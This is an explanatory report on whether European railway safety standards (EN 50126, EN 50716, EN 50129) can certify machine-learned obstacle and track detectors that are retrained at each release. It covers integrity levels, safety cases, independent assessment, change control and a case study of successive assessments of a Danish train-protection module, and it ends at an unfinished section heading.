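# Can Europe's railway safety standards certify machine-learned perception that is retrained at every software release?

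## What are the standards, and what is learned perception?

Railway suppliers in Europe develop safety-related electronics and software to a family of standards from CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization. Before a system enters service, the standards require documented evidence that it is safe enough for its use and an independent assessment of that evidence. The standards apply again when the supplier changes the software. This is the hard requirement for machine-learned perception, which is software that engineers train on example images to recognise track, people or obstacles.

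The research project safe.trAIn aims to produce a sound safety case (the structured, documented demonstration of safety) for a driverless regional train in an open environment, according to *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024). One component is a track detector, which takes a camera image and marks each pixel with a 1 if it belongs to the track and a 0 if it does not. Suppose a supplier finds that such a detector, already in service, misses rails under wet leaves. Engineers collect a few thousand autumn images, retrain the detector and put the result into the next release. The new release has the same source code but a different file of learned numbers, which may change the detector's output for any image, including pictures of dry track in July that the old version marked correctly.

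### Watching the track without a driver

Engineers sort automatic train operation into grades of automation (GoA), which *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines by who does what. At GoA 0 the driver does everything. At GoA 1 the driver still drives by hand, but a protection system supervises. At GoA 2 the system controls traction and brakes while the driver supervises. GoA 3 has no driver, though staff remain on board. At GoA 4 the system handles everything, including passenger transfer and emergencies.

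Machine perception comes in at GoA 3, because up to GoA 2 someone in the cab watches the line ahead. *RailGoerl24* (2025), which presents an image dataset for training person detectors, counts this watch among the driver's main tasks and calls it the most challenging one on the way to GoA 3 and GoA 4. Driverless metros such as the Nuremberg U-Bahn need no onboard computer vision because they run on closed tracks. An open main line has level crossings and unfenced stretches, and obstacles there range from natural objects to metal parts and living beings, according to *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026). That feasibility study covers another of the driver's duties, noticing that the train has hit or run over something.

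The German project AutomatedTrain, which ended in September 2026, shows the replacement in practice. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a trade-fair handbook by the project partners, describes a Siemens Mireo train that drives itself from a siding to a platform at a test centre, at no more than 40 km/h. Sensors scan the route, and the system compares what they detect with a digital map so that it does not mistake a signal post for an obstacle. If something is in the way, the system decides whether to sound the horn, brake or inform the control centre. A second train, on the Stuttgart S-Bahn network, carried a different object detection system in shadow mode, meaning the system ran during normal operation without acting on the train.

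The speed limit makes the task much easier. A train braking at a steady 1 metre per second squared stops in a distance of v²/2, which is about 62 metres from 40 km/h and about 990 metres from 160 km/h, not counting reaction time. At the higher speed, the perception system would have to recognise a person from so far away that the person fills very few pixels.

### Networks, weights and releases

The usual tool for such recognition is a neural network, a long formula that takes in pixel values, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs a label such as "track" or "obstacle on the track". The multipliers are called weights. An image network has millions of them, and engineers choose none of them by hand.

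In symbols, the output is y = f(x, w), where x is the image and w the full set of weights. Programmers write f. Training finds w: a program runs the network on images that people have already labelled, measures how far each answer lies from its label, and adjusts all the weights slightly so that the average error falls,

L(w) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ ),

where N is the number of labelled images, yᵢ the label of image xᵢ, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. The program repeats this many thousands of times. A reviewer can read every line of f and learn next to nothing about whether the network will see a child between the rails, since that depends on w. The trained network, f together with its weights, is what the term "perception model" stands for here.

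After training, engineers normally freeze the model's weights, so the model in service always gives the same answer for the same image. Each retrained release replaces one frozen set of weights with another. Testers can examine the new model for as long as they like before release, but they must do so again each time. A system that learned in service would pose a different problem, because its weights would keep changing while the train carried passengers. After a week, every train in a fleet might behave differently, and nobody could have tested those models in advance.

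Developers expect to retrain often. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), which also comes out of safe.trAIn, argues that a driverless train needs a process in which the learned functions are developed, verified and assessed for safety in a continuous loop. MLOps is the industry's term for running machine learning as this kind of production cycle. A supplier cannot plausibly claim that new weights leave the software unchanged, because CENELEC's *EN 50716* (2023), the current software standard, defines software as including the data of an information processing system along with its programs, and weights are data.

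### The family of standards

EN 50126, published in two parts in 2017, covers the whole system. It sets out a life cycle from concept to disposal, including a method for identifying hazards, assessing risks, setting safety requirements and dividing them among the system's functions. EN 50128 covered the software of control and protection systems. EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling, including their hardware, and prescribes the safety case that collects the safety evidence. These three standards form the railway counterpart of EN 61508, the general series on the functional safety of electronic systems.

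Much of the writing on learned perception still cites EN 50128. The safe.trAIn process paper, for example, lists EN 50128 and EN 50129 beside EN 50126-1 and EN 50657, a related standard for software on board trains. EN 50716 has since replaced both EN 50128 and EN 50657. CENELEC approved it on 30 October 2023 and gave its members until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. Until then, as the Austrian standards body OVE (2024) noted in its national foreword, suppliers could still use the old texts. That date has now passed, but a supplier may still treat software developed under any version of the older standards as compliant when reusing it in a new project. CENELEC also left some entries blank to keep the clause numbers largely unchanged. The changes it lists as significant include closer alignment with EN 50126 and new guidance on life-cycle models and on modelling.

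CENELEC approved a new edition of EN 50129, *EN 50129* (2026), on 20 April 2026 and published it in May. Its main changes concern safety qualification tests, tools, cybersecurity, insulation and the treatment of the lowest integrity grade. National bodies must adopt it by 31 May 2027 and withdraw conflicting standards, including the 2018 edition, by 31 May 2029. Until then, a supplier may meet either edition, and a partly modified system can have new parts that comply with the 2026 edition and old parts that comply with the 2018 edition.

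The two editions may also differ in legal standing for a while. *EN 50129* (Information system Product regulation, 2018), an entry in a Czech database, lists the 2018 edition as harmonised under the EU directive on rail interoperability, so anything that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the directive's matching requirements. The Estonian body EVS (2026) lists no directive for the new edition, which it adopted with effect from 2 June 2026.

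EN 50716 applies to software both for signalling and for applications on board rolling stock, so for the software it hardly matters whether a camera on the front of a train counts as signalling. Applying EN 50129, the signalling standard, to the whole system takes some argument. Under the 2018 definition, reproduced in the Dutch standards institute's edition (NEN, 2018), signalling includes any system that keeps the movement of trains under control and protection by sending instructions or warnings to trains or trackside equipment. On board, it extends up to the interface with the brakes and traction. An obstacle detector that orders the train to brake fits that definition reasonably well, and the safe.trAIn developers treat EN 50129 as one of their governing texts. A detector that only alerts a driver fits less obviously.

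### Integrity levels and kinds of fault

A safety integrity level, or SIL, grades how dependable a safety-related function must be, from SIL 1 up to SIL 4. To find the level, analysts start from a hazard, such as a train running on towards a person without braking, and use risk analysis to set a tolerable hourly rate for it. They divide that rate among the functions whose failure could cause the hazard, which gives each function a tolerable functional failure rate. A table converts this rate into a SIL. The bands below come from the edition published by NEN; the foreword to the 2026 edition lists no significant change to the annex that contains them.

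| Level | Tolerable rate of dangerous failure, per hour and function | At that rate, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | over 100 million hours, up to 1 billion |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | over 10 million hours, up to 100 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | over 1 million hours, up to 10 million |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | over 100,000 hours, up to 1 million |
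| Basic Integrity | 10⁻⁵ or higher | 100,000 hours or fewer |

If each of 100 trains runs 5,000 hours a year, the fleet runs 500,000 hours a year. At the highest failure rate SIL 4 allows, the function would fail dangerously about once every 200 years across the fleet, compared with about five times a year at the highest rate SIL 1 allows.

Basic Integrity is the grade below SIL 1. (The 2018 wording left a rate of exactly 10⁻⁵ in no grade; the November 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026) assigns it to Basic Integrity.) Software takes the level of the function it serves. EN 50716 requires an assessor for software at SIL 1 to SIL 4, but not for Basic Integrity. It requires one set of techniques for SIL 1 and SIL 2 and another for SIL 3 and SIL 4.

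The table gives failure rates per hour, whereas developers measure a perception model's failures per image or per obstacle. Converting between them requires an estimate of how often obstacles occur. If a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours and the model misses one obstacle in 1,000, the dangerous failure rate is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is inside the SIL 2 band. This rate alone does not qualify the model for SIL 2, because EN 50129 also requires the supplier to meet that level's conditions on quality management, safety management and technical safety.

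This rule rests on the difference between random and systematic faults. A random fault arises unpredictably, as when a memory chip fails. A systematic fault is one that people introduce during specification, design, construction or some later stage. CENELEC treats every software fault as systematic, and a perception model's mistakes fit that description because the same image and the same weights produce the same miss every time. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, gives the example of two similar vehicles standing on a level crossing, where the network correctly classifies one as an obstacle but not the other. Duplicated hardware protects against a chip failure, but a second copy of the same network would miss the same vehicle. The study points out that EN 50129 accepts the redundancy argument only for random hardware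 faults.

The standards put no number on systematic faults. EN 50129 states that quantifying them is infeasible, and the introduction to EN 50716 says there is no known way to prove that safety-related software of any real complexity is free of faults. Instead, the standards set out development methods for each safety integrity level, stricter at the higher levels. Once a supplier has followed them, it need not consider systematic failures again when it shows that the function meets its target failure rate. Learned perception fits this approach badly. Its errors are systematic by definition, so the standards handle them through the quality of the development method. Yet engineers know those errors mainly as frequencies, from counting misses on test images, and the weights that cause them come from an optimisation that no designer specified step by step.

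### What "certify" means

CENELEC's standards set requirements but do not themselves certify anything. An assessor, independent of the project team, judges whether a particular system or piece of software meets those requirements and is fit for its purpose. A safety authority then decides whether the system may operate. EN 50129 lists safety authorities among its intended users, but CENELEC states in the scope that the standard defines no approval process for them. The standard's definitions also distinguish safety approval, which the authority gives, from safety acceptance, which the final user gives.

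AutomatedTrain shows how far apart these acts can be. The project followed EN 50126 for the first five phases of the life cycle, which end with the system's architecture and the division of requirements among its parts, and TÜV Süd was its independent assessor. System acceptance does not come until phase ten. In its press release, *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, Siemens presents the runs as a demonstration of technical feasibility and speaks of groundwork for "the subsequent approval of such technologies". Whether the standards can certify a retrained release therefore depends on whether a supplier can produce, for each new set of weights, evidence that satisfies the text, that an assessor can accept, and that an authority can act on before the next set is ready.

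## What must a safety case show, and who assesses it?

A supplier's evidence for a release goes into the safety case, which must show that the supplier controlled quality and managed safety throughout, and that the design is technically safe. The supplier submits the safety case with the system requirements, the risk assessment results, the safety requirements and an independent assessor's report. The railway company that will use the system then grants or refuses safety acceptance based on these documents.

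The details below follow the 2018 edition as NEN published it. The clauses on application conditions (5.3.13), independent assessment (5.3.15), the structure of the safety case (7.1) and acceptance (8.1) have the same numbers in the 2026 edition. In the foreword to that edition, CENELEC lists no significant changes to the assessor's role or to application conditions, though much of the detail on the technical safety report has moved into a table. CENELEC's November 2024 draft defined a safety case in exactly the same words as the 2018 edition.

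### From system definition to safety management

Part 1 of the safety case defines the system. For an obstacle detector, it would identify the camera, the computer, the program and the weights file, with version numbers and the status of every design document. When the supplier reissues the safety case after a change, Part 1 must refer to a release note that gives the complete configuration and the old and new versions of every modified item. The release note would therefore list a retrained weights file even if nothing else had changed.

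Part 2 reports on quality management, which is meant to reduce human error and therefore the risk of systematic faults. NEN lists design control, procurement and staff training among the typical subjects. The list does not include training data, but a firm that labels images for the supplier fits under procurement, and training the model can build the firm's labelling mistakes into the weights.

Part 3, on safety management, shows that the project kept a safety plan and a hazard log, wrote safety requirements, and verified and validated the result. The hazard log would contain entries such as "train runs on towards a person without braking", each with its risk and the measures that control it. Part 3 also shows that the right people did the work. Designers may not verify or validate their own system, and at SIL 3 and SIL 4 the validator may not report to the project manager.

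The supplier must also write rules for monitoring the system in service, to check that the assumptions behind the original assessment still hold. For example, if the risk analysis assumed one obstacle in 10,000 hours, someone has to record how often obstacles actually occur.

### The technical safety report

Part 4, the technical safety report, contains the engineering evidence in six sections. The first describes the design and the principles its safety relies on.

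The second section demonstrates correct operation with no random faults present. Most evidence about a perception model belongs here, because a model can miss a person even when the camera is clean and all the hardware works. The supplier must show how the design fulfils each safety requirement, for example by design principles, calculations, test results or safety analyses. An engineer can trace a rule such as "brake if the section ahead is occupied" to particular lines of code, but no such lines exist for "detect a standing adult at 300 metres in daylight", so the supplier must rely almost entirely on test results. This section must also include the software validation report and show compliance with the software standard.

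In the third section, the supplier calculates the effect of random hardware faults and shows how the system detects them and reaches a safe state. Typical faults in a detector would be a frozen video stream or corrupted memory. NEN gives a checksum or a second copy as suitable checks for memory whose contents do not change, and either would work for stored weights. A matching checksum shows that the train carries the weights the supplier released, but not whether those weights recognise people.

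The same section must describe technical measures against systematic faults that survived development. The supplier must prevent these faults, as far as reasonably practicable, from creating an unacceptable risk. The standard gives the example of an architecture in which an accident stays unlikely even if a subsystem designed to be safe fails dangerously. Annex B has only one paragraph and that example on this requirement, whereas Annex C has about twenty pages on how resistors, capacitors and other components fail. Learned perception needs more guidance on systematic faults than on component failures.

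Section four deals with external influences such as climate, vibration, electrical conditions and unauthorised access. The safety case is valid only within the range of these influences that the system requirements specify. Most of the listed influences, such as frost, dust and condensation, harm equipment, but weather also changes the camera's image. Fresh snow can hide the rails without damaging the camera. The supplier therefore needs to include visual conditions in the system requirements, along with temperatures and vibration levels. Together with the permitted lines and speeds, these conditions make up the detector's operational domain, the range within which the system is approved to work.

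The fifth section sets out the application conditions, and the sixth reports the safety qualification tests, carried out in real operation. The railway company and the supplier agree how long these tests last, based on the system's novelty and complexity; the 2018 text sets no minimum. A system may enter service for these tests before final approval, but only with precautions, because the case for its safety still depends partly on the results. For an obstacle detector, a driver at the controls would be an obvious precaution. The supplier must complete the tests before the railway relies fully on the system for safety.

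### Safety-related application conditions

A safety-related application condition is something others must do, or avoid doing, for the safety case to hold. The supplier must create one whenever the product alone cannot fully meet a safety requirement.

Suppose tests in fog, with visibility down to 200 metres, show that a detector reliably recognises a person at up to 180 metres. A train at 60 km/h that brakes at 1 metre per second squared stops in about 139 metres. If the system takes two seconds to react, the train covers another 33 metres, for a total of about 172 metres. The supplier could then write the condition below, using the template in EN 50129.

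| Field | Invented example for an obstacle detector |
|---|---|
| Identifier | OD-07 |
| Title | Speed limit in fog |
| Origin | Validation report, fog tests |
| Hazard | Train runs on towards a person without braking in time |
| Receiver | Train operator |
| Text | Do not exceed 60 km/h when visibility is between 200 m and 500 m. Stop driverless running below 200 m. |
| Verification | Test that visibility readings on the line trigger the limit |

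Every condition must relate to at least one hazard. If the supplier cannot name the hazard, either the rule is not a safety condition or the hazard analysis is incomplete. Each condition's text must be unambiguous, complete, auditable and understandable without other documents, and it must not refer to anything the receiver cannot access.

These rules are awkward to apply to a perception model. Its developers often know little more about its limits than that it works on scenes like those in their data set, but an operator cannot inspect the data set or judge whether tomorrow's scene resembles it. NEN also advises suppliers to avoid conditions that are impossible or unreasonable to apply. The supplier therefore has to express what it knows about the data in quantities that an operator can check, such as visibility, speed or the height of the sun. Some weaknesses cannot be expressed this way.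 If the model recognises one vehicle on a level crossing but misses a similar one, no instruction to the operator will keep the second vehicle away, so the supplier must deal with the hazard in the design.

Part 6 of the safety case concludes that the system is adequately safe if the conditions are met. That conclusion does not cover a train whose operator ignores one of them, such as the fog limit.

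### Products, applications and lines

EN 50129 defines three kinds of safety case. A generic product safety case covers a detector without tying it to one kind of use. A generic application safety case covers a class of uses, such as regional trains on lines with level crossings, and includes the process for adapting the system to each line. A specific application safety case covers the detector on a particular fleet and line, and includes evidence that the map data are correct, fitters mounted the cameras as designed, and the installation passed its on-site tests.

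Part 5 links these documents by naming the safety cases on which this one depends, giving the relevant product versions, and showing that the supplier has fulfilled each condition in those cases or passed it on. For example, the product case might set the fog limit. The application case could partly fulfil it with an interface that lets a control centre lower the speed. The case for the line would then show that the interface works there and make the operator responsible for measuring visibility. Generic products usually carry more conditions, because their suppliers know less about how customers will use them.

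This arrangement saves work because an assessor examining a specific application may refer to an earlier assessment of the generic product instead of repeating it. Other railways should also base their acceptance of the product on that assessment. CENELEC calls this cross-acceptance and does not allow it for specific applications.

A change low in the chain can cancel much of the saving. If one detector has two generic applications and runs on five lines, seven safety cases rest on the product case. New weights create a new version of the product. The retrained model might perform better overall but recognise people in fog only within 150 metres. The speed limit for the train that needs 172 metres to stop would then have to fall to about 55 km/h, and someone would have to change the settings, the operating rules and the evidence on all five lines.

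A supplier that expects to retrain could accept slower trains and set a stricter speed limit from the start. At 40 km/h the same train needs 84 metres to stop, so the condition would still hold for any new model that recognises people at 85 metres in fog.

### Two assessments

Two kinds of assessor examine this material, and people easily confuse them. CENELEC notes in EN 50716's definition of "assessor" that the role is specific to software and differs from that of assessors in other standards. The table compares this software assessor with the independent safety assessor of EN 50129.

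| | Software assessment | Independent safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | EN 50716, 6.4 | EN 50129, 5.3.15 |
| Question | Does the software meet its requirements at its SIL, and is it fit for its purpose? | Does the system comply with EN 50129, did the safety process work, and is the system fit for its purpose? |
| Choice of assessor | The supplier or the customer appoints one | The railway company accepts one, or the assessor already has acceptance under the legal framework |
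| Independence | Outside the project team and organisationally separate from everyone with another project role | Outside the project team, independent of design, operating and maintenance staff, and not reporting to the project manager |
| Powers | See all project documents, agree the validation plan, audit, witness tests, ask for more verification and validation | Choose the methods, including interviews, analyses, audits, witnessing tests and physical inspections |
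| Report | Conclusion, recommendations, and each non-conformity with its effect on the result | The work done to judge whether the design meets its requirements, and possibly extra conditions for operation |
| At Basic Integrity | None | Only the process up to the allocation of the integrity level |

Both assessors may work for the supplier if they meet the independence rules. EN 50716 gives the authority to release the software to the validator, not to either assessor. Clause 5.3.15 does not expressly entitle the safety assessor to order more tests, but the railway company's acceptance is subject to the results of the assessment, so an unconvinced assessor has considerable leverage to obtain them.

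The last row of the table matters a great deal for learned perception because a supplier who successfully argues that a perception model needs only Basic Integrity does not have to submit the model's weights, data and test results to independent scrutiny under these two standards. The software must still meet the requirements for Basic Integrity under clause 6.4.1.2 of EN 50716. The 2026 edition of EN 50129 also gives Basic Integrity functions their own safety report clause (7.6) and a column in the tables of techniques.

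Under clause 6.4.4.2, software that already has an assessor's report need not undergo a new assessment, but a second assessor must check that the first confirmed a sufficient SIL and that the software suits its new use and environment. A model assessed for open farmland could fail that check on a line through tunnels, even if its weights were unchanged. The second assessor cannot simply reuse the report for a retrained model, because the first assessed different software.

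### What the assessor must know

Under clause 6.4.4.7, the software assessor judges whether the project chose suitable techniques from Annex A for the required integrity level, how much of the software each one covered, and whether they were applied properly. Annex A includes coding standards, static analysis and test coverage for code. These techniques check the code but not the network's weights. A plain image network executes the same instructions for every picture, so a test with a single photograph can cover nearly every line. The assessor needs data sets and statistics to judge the weights.

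Under Table B.7 of EN 50716, an assessor must be competent in the domain and technologies under assessment, able to check that the project used a suitable combination of methods, and able to weigh different kinds of evidence together. The table also lists analytical thinking and good observation. It does not mention statistics or machine learning, and it sets no examination or minimum years of experience. But the plain meaning of "technologies" includes neural networks when the software under assessment is one, so a specialist in signalling software who cannot evaluate a test set does not meet the requirement.

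If a detector misses nobody in 3,000 independent test images, an assessor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate under those conditions is below about 0.1 per cent. If the images come from 30 video clips of 100 nearly identical frames each, the evidence is closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 10 per cent. The test report might look the same in both cases, so the assessor has to ask how the team collected the images, whether any came from the same journeys as the training data, and who checked the labels.

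The assessor must also evaluate the project staff's competence against Annex B, which describes nine roles, from requirements manager to configuration manager. It has no role for the person who selects or labels training data. The supplier can fill this gap without waiting for a new standard, because clause 5.2.2.1 requires it to define in the software quality assurance plan any additional competence that a role needs. The assessor can then hold the project to that definition.

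Under EN 50716, from SIL 1 upwards, the designer or implementer of a software component must not also be its tester. One stated purpose of this independence between roles is to make it less likely that people in different roles share a misconception. If one engineer assembles both the training and the test images and never thinks of a person in a wheelchair on a level crossing, the model may fail to recognise such a person and the test will not reveal the failure. An assessor who treats the choice of training images as design work would have good reason to insist that somebody else choose the test images.

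## What must be done for each new software release?

A safety case and its assessments apply to one identified version of the software. A supplier that changes the software must work out which evidence still holds and replace the rest. EN 50716 sets out the steps in its clauses on change control (6.6), deployment (9.1) and maintenance (9.2).

In a hypothetical obstacle detector, a perception model examines ten images a second, and a few lines of ordinary code order the train to brake once the model has reported an obstacle in five images in a row. The operator wants the train to react sooner, so the supplier proposes braking after three, without changing the model's weights.

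### Major or minor?

The supplier opens a software change record, which gives the version concerned, the fault or requested enhancement, the change required and the source of the request. Every reported problem or enhancement needs a safety impact analysis. If trains in service already have the fault, the supplier must also limit the risk while it investigates, for example by asking the operator to run them more slowly. Programmers may not implement the change until someone has authorised it.

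Before work starts, the supplier must also decide whether the change is major or minor (clause 9.2.4.2). It records the decision and the reasons for it, and submits them to the validator. At SIL 1 to SIL 4, the assessor also evaluates the decision and records the result in the software assessment report.

Under clause 1.9 of EN 50716, the whole standard applies to existing software after a major modification, but only clause 9.2 applies after a minor one. The difference is greatest for old software. A supplier that makes a major modification to code it wrote 20 years ago could have to produce requirements, design documents and test specifications that never existed in the form the standard requires. After a minor modification, it can keep the old documents and add to them.

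A minor change still needs thorough checking. Clause 9.2 requires verification and validation of every modification, and assessment as well at SIL 1 to SIL 4. Maintainers need at least the same expertise, tools, planning and independence as the original developers. A supplier would also struggle to justify to an assessor why it had skipped the rules on impact analysis in clause 6.6. The wording that "only 9.2 applies" to a minor change seems to exclude those rules, but clause 9.2 refers to 6.6, and 6.6.4.2 covers "all changes".

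The definitions in EN 50716 do not include "major" or "minor", and clause 9.2 sets no limit in lines of code. The supplier first judges whether a change is major or minor, and has a commercial interest in calling it minor. At Basic Integrity, no independent assessor reviews that judgement. Changing a five to a three in the braking code would probably pass as minor, but rewriting the detector to combine camera and radar would not.

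### Impact analysis

The impact analysis covers the whole system, including hardware, other software, users and surroundings. In the braking example, the detector now needs 0.3 seconds of images instead of 0.5, so at 60 km/h the train begins to brake about 3 metres earlier. But a plastic bag that drifts across the picture for 0.4 seconds will now also stop the train, and standing passengers may fall. The analysis must therefore cover false alarms as well as missed obstacles.

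The analysis must also state which verification, validation and assessment the supplier will repeat. If a release contains several changes, the analysis must consider their cumulative impact, and according to a note to clause 6.6.4.1, they may together require a complete retest. Suppose the same release also contains a new camera driver that delivers 20 images a second. The driver alone would cut the detector's waiting time from 0.5 to 0.25 seconds. Together with the new braking rule, it would cut the wait to 0.15 seconds, and the train would stop for objects that it would not have stopped for after either change alone.

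The supplier then goes back to an appropriate phase of the software life cycle and repeats all later phases (6.6.4.2). The right phase depends on where the change begins. If the software requirements specify five images, the supplier returns to the requirements and works forward through architecture, component design, coding, integration and final validation. If the requirements always specified three and a programmer typed five by mistake, the supplier can return to the coding of that component.

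### Testing again

Clause 9.2.4.10 requires revalidation, regression testing and reassessment to the extent that the integrity level demands. Regression testing reruns old tests on the new version to find cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The people who revalidate the software must be as independent as those who originally validated it.

The clause allows three scopes for revalidation: only the changed components, all components the analysis identifies as affected, or the complete system. The software validation plan must address this choice. For the new braking rule, the supplier might test the component that counts images and the one that sends the brake command, but not the one that reads the map.

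The tests and their data go into a maintenance record, which the supplier must set up before the first release and keep for as long as it maintains the software. The record also contains the configuration history and refers to every change record. An assessor can start there when checking whether several minor changes have added up to a major one.

EN 50716 has no faster procedure for urgent releases. Its introduction mentions the conflict between quick security updates and safety, and concludes that suppliers should thoroughly develop, test, validate and approve safety-related software before any update.

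### Release and rollback

Before delivery, the supplier records the software baseline, the exact set of items that make up the release. The supplier must be able to reproduce the release for as long as that baseline is in use (9.1.4.3). For compiled software, this usually means keeping the source code, the compiler and its settings. The clause does not specify whether the supplier must be able to rebuild the program or can simply store a copy of it.

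The software must identify its own version during and after loading, and a deployment record must show that the intended version reached the train. The supplier also has to know which release each installation has, so that it can find every affected train if a critical fault is found. If different versions of a component must coexist, configuration management must ensure that this causes no harm.

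A procedure for rolling back to the previous release must be available whenever someone installs a new one (9.1.4.10). If the quicker braking rule causes a dozen needless emergency stops in its first week, the operator can restore the old software. It may also have to restore the old operating rules. For example, if the operator had raised the speed limit in fog because the new version braked sooner, a train running the old software at the new limit would no longer stop in time.

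### The safety case after a modification

EN 50716 covers only the software. For the whole system, clause 8.3 of EN 50129 requires the supplier to assess each change request's impact on safety, using the existing safety documents. In NEN's text of the 2018 edition, if a modification could affect the safety of the system, associated systems or the environment, the appropriate part of the safety life cycle must be repeated. The supplier must control the modification by the same quality, safety and technical criteria as a new design.

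All the relevant documents, including the safety case, then need an update or a supplement. A supplement saves a great deal of work, because the supplier can attach an analysis of the change to a safety case of several hundred pages without revising it.

Clause 8.3 limits the overall effect of a modification, which must not "unacceptably reduce the level of safety", so the supplier does not have to show that the new version matches the old one in every situation. The supplier could argue that a slight loss in one situation is acceptable, but only after identifying that loss.

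The clause keeps its number and title in the 2026 edition, and CENELEC lists no significant change to clause 8. The new edition applies to modifications of previously accepted systems as far as reasonably practicable. EVS notes that the 2018 edition keeps its presumption of conformity with EU rail rules until the Official Journal publishes an amendment. EU law determines whether a changed vehicle also needs a new authorisation.

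### One train-control module, version by version

Banedanmark, which manages Denmark's railway infrastructure, wanted trains fitted with the European Train Control System (ETCS) to run on lines that still had an older Danish protection system, ZUB 123. Siemens developed a module for this, STM-DK, to SIL 4, and Banedanmark engaged the Norwegian research institute SINTEF as independent safety assessor. The module consists of conventional software, and SINTEF issued new editions of its assessment report for successive versions.

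| Version | Date of SINTEF's report | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 03.00.07 | 30 October 2015 | Revised customer requirements, then correction of errors |
| 03.00.08 | 6 July 2016 | Functions adjusted after tests |
| 03.00.09 | 19 December 2017 | Adaptation to a new release of the European specifications |
| 03.00.10 | 18 October 2018 | Four defects corrected |
| 03.00.11 | 19 February 2019 | One defect corrected, in one line of code |
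| 03.00.12 | 23 November 2020 | One defect corrected (100 lines), two requested changes (121 lines) |
| 03.00.13 | 8 April 2021 | Two requested changes (205 lines) |

SINTEF used EN 50128 and the 2003 edition of EN 50129, which today's standards have since replaced. Siemens classified version 03.00.10 as a minor change under EN 50128, so clause 9.2 applied. It classified the next three versions the same way.

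The smallest of them, 03.00.11, corrected a fault found on a train. The module responded incorrectly when the train passed an invalid balise, a transponder on the track that sends data to trains. Siemens judged the fault not to be safety-relevant because the module reacted by braking. The correction did not change the requirements, architecture, application rules or interface to the ETCS computer. Siemens still repeated the train movement that had exposed the fault, tested the new version on the target hardware, reviewed the source code and ran all unit tests of the Gateway, one of the module's main software components.

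To cover this version, Johansen (2019), in *Safety Assessment Report*, added a section of about a page to the earlier assessment and updated the introduction, conclusion and list of references. Johansen repeated the rest, judging most of it still valid. Siemens issued its plan for the update on 22 January 2019, and SINTEF finished the assessment four weeks later.

The next version involved more changes. *Safety Assessment Report* (Lyngby and Johansen, 2021) describes a defect in every earlier release that left a stored entry in place when the software should have deleted it. Banedanmark had also asked for a new text on the driver's display and a speed check. ETCS sometimes supplied an unsafe estimate of the train's speed, so the module was to warn the driver when the estimate and the upper speed value differed too much.

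Siemens classed both the defect and the speed check as safety-relevant in its records, but still called the release minor. It argued that the architecture had not changed and that the new lines were a tiny share of the Gateway's 29,988. (Its safety note gives 100 lines as 0.033 per cent, which should be 0.33.) It also described the two requested changes as a clarification of the requirements, which understates them, because they added a warning that the module had never given before.

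On test runs, Banedanmark found that wheels slipping or sliding made the estimated speed wrong more often than expected, so the check raised false alarms. Version 03.00.13 therefore compared the upper speed value with the lower one instead. The analysis for 03.00.12 had correctly identified which code would change, but it could not show how often real wheels would slip.

Banedanmark's other request for 03.00.13 concerned Vectron locomotives, which have a spare driver's display. The module applied the emergency brake if it lost contact with the display for more than 1.8 seconds, and switching to the spare usually took longer. Siemens raised the limit to 5 seconds. A hazard workshop concluded that the change did no harm, because the module still controlled the train during the extra 3.2 seconds.

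SINTEF carried over a lot of evidence from earlier versions. The safety case and verification report for 03.00.10 remained the basis for the next three versions, together with the change records and safety notes for each update. For 03.00.13, Siemens also updated the system validation report. The formal field tests dated from October 2016, when a train with version 03.00.07 covered 2,420 km in eight days and logged four errors, none of which SINTEF considered a safety problem. Lyngby and Johansen accept this evidence, although they point out that the tests did not explicitly cover 03.00.08 and 03.00.09 and that Siemens reported no further field tests for 03.00.10.

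SINTEF "sees nothing that speaks against approving" version 03.00.13 for specific applications, provided that those who use it meet the conditions in the safety case. SINTEF imposes no new conditions and makes one recommendation, about decommissioning.

This treatment looks reasonable for such small changes, with two reservations. First, each safety note counts only the lines changed in its own release. The changes from 03.00.11 to 03.00.13 total 427 lines, or about 1.4 per cent of the Gateway. That is still little, but a supplier could keep making small changes for years without any single release looking major. The requirement to consider cumulative impact is the main protection against this. Second, SINTEF's earlier reports remained valid for their own versions, but the 2021 report replaced the one for 03.00.12, so an operator that went back to that version would need to check whether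 its approval was still valid.

The pace was also slow by the standards of machine learning. The seven reports came about eleven months apart on average, and the last two updates each took about ten weeks from Siemens's plan to SINTEF's report.

### Tracing and bounding the effects

SINTEF could reassess so little each time because everyone involved assumed that engineers can trace the effects of a change and put a boundary around them. Let A be the set of situations in which the change can alter what the software does. Outside A, the old and new versions must behave identically:

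f_new(x) = f_old(x) for every situation x outside A.

Old test results for situations outside A then remain valid, and the supplier has to produce new evidence only for those inside.

Raising the display limit from 1.8 to 5 seconds is an example. If the module loses contact for less than 1.8 seconds, nothing changes. If the gap lasts between 1.8 and 5 seconds, the train no longer makes an emergency stop. If it lasts longer, the train still stops, but the brake command comes 3.2 seconds later. An engineer can work this out from the code before running any tests, so the workshop could concentrate on the cases where the train's behaviour changes.

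Several requirements in EN 50716 help suppliers draw such boundaries. A software component must have well-defined interfaces and behaviour and cover a specific subset of the requirements. Suppliers must be able to trace requirements through the design and code to the tests. They must demonstrate that any item they cannot adequately trace does not affect the safety or integrity of the system (6.5.4.17).

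Even in conventional software the boundary can be wrong. A new routine may run slowly and delay another that shares its processor, or overwrite memory it should not touch. Running all the Gateway's unit tests after changing one line was a sensible precaution against such mistakes within the component.

Retraining makes the assumption much harder to defend, because new weights can change the model's output for any image. A supplier that cannot show where the effects of a change end cannot justify either of the two narrower scopes in clause 9.2.4.10 and must revalidate the complete system.

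## Do the standards allow machine learning?

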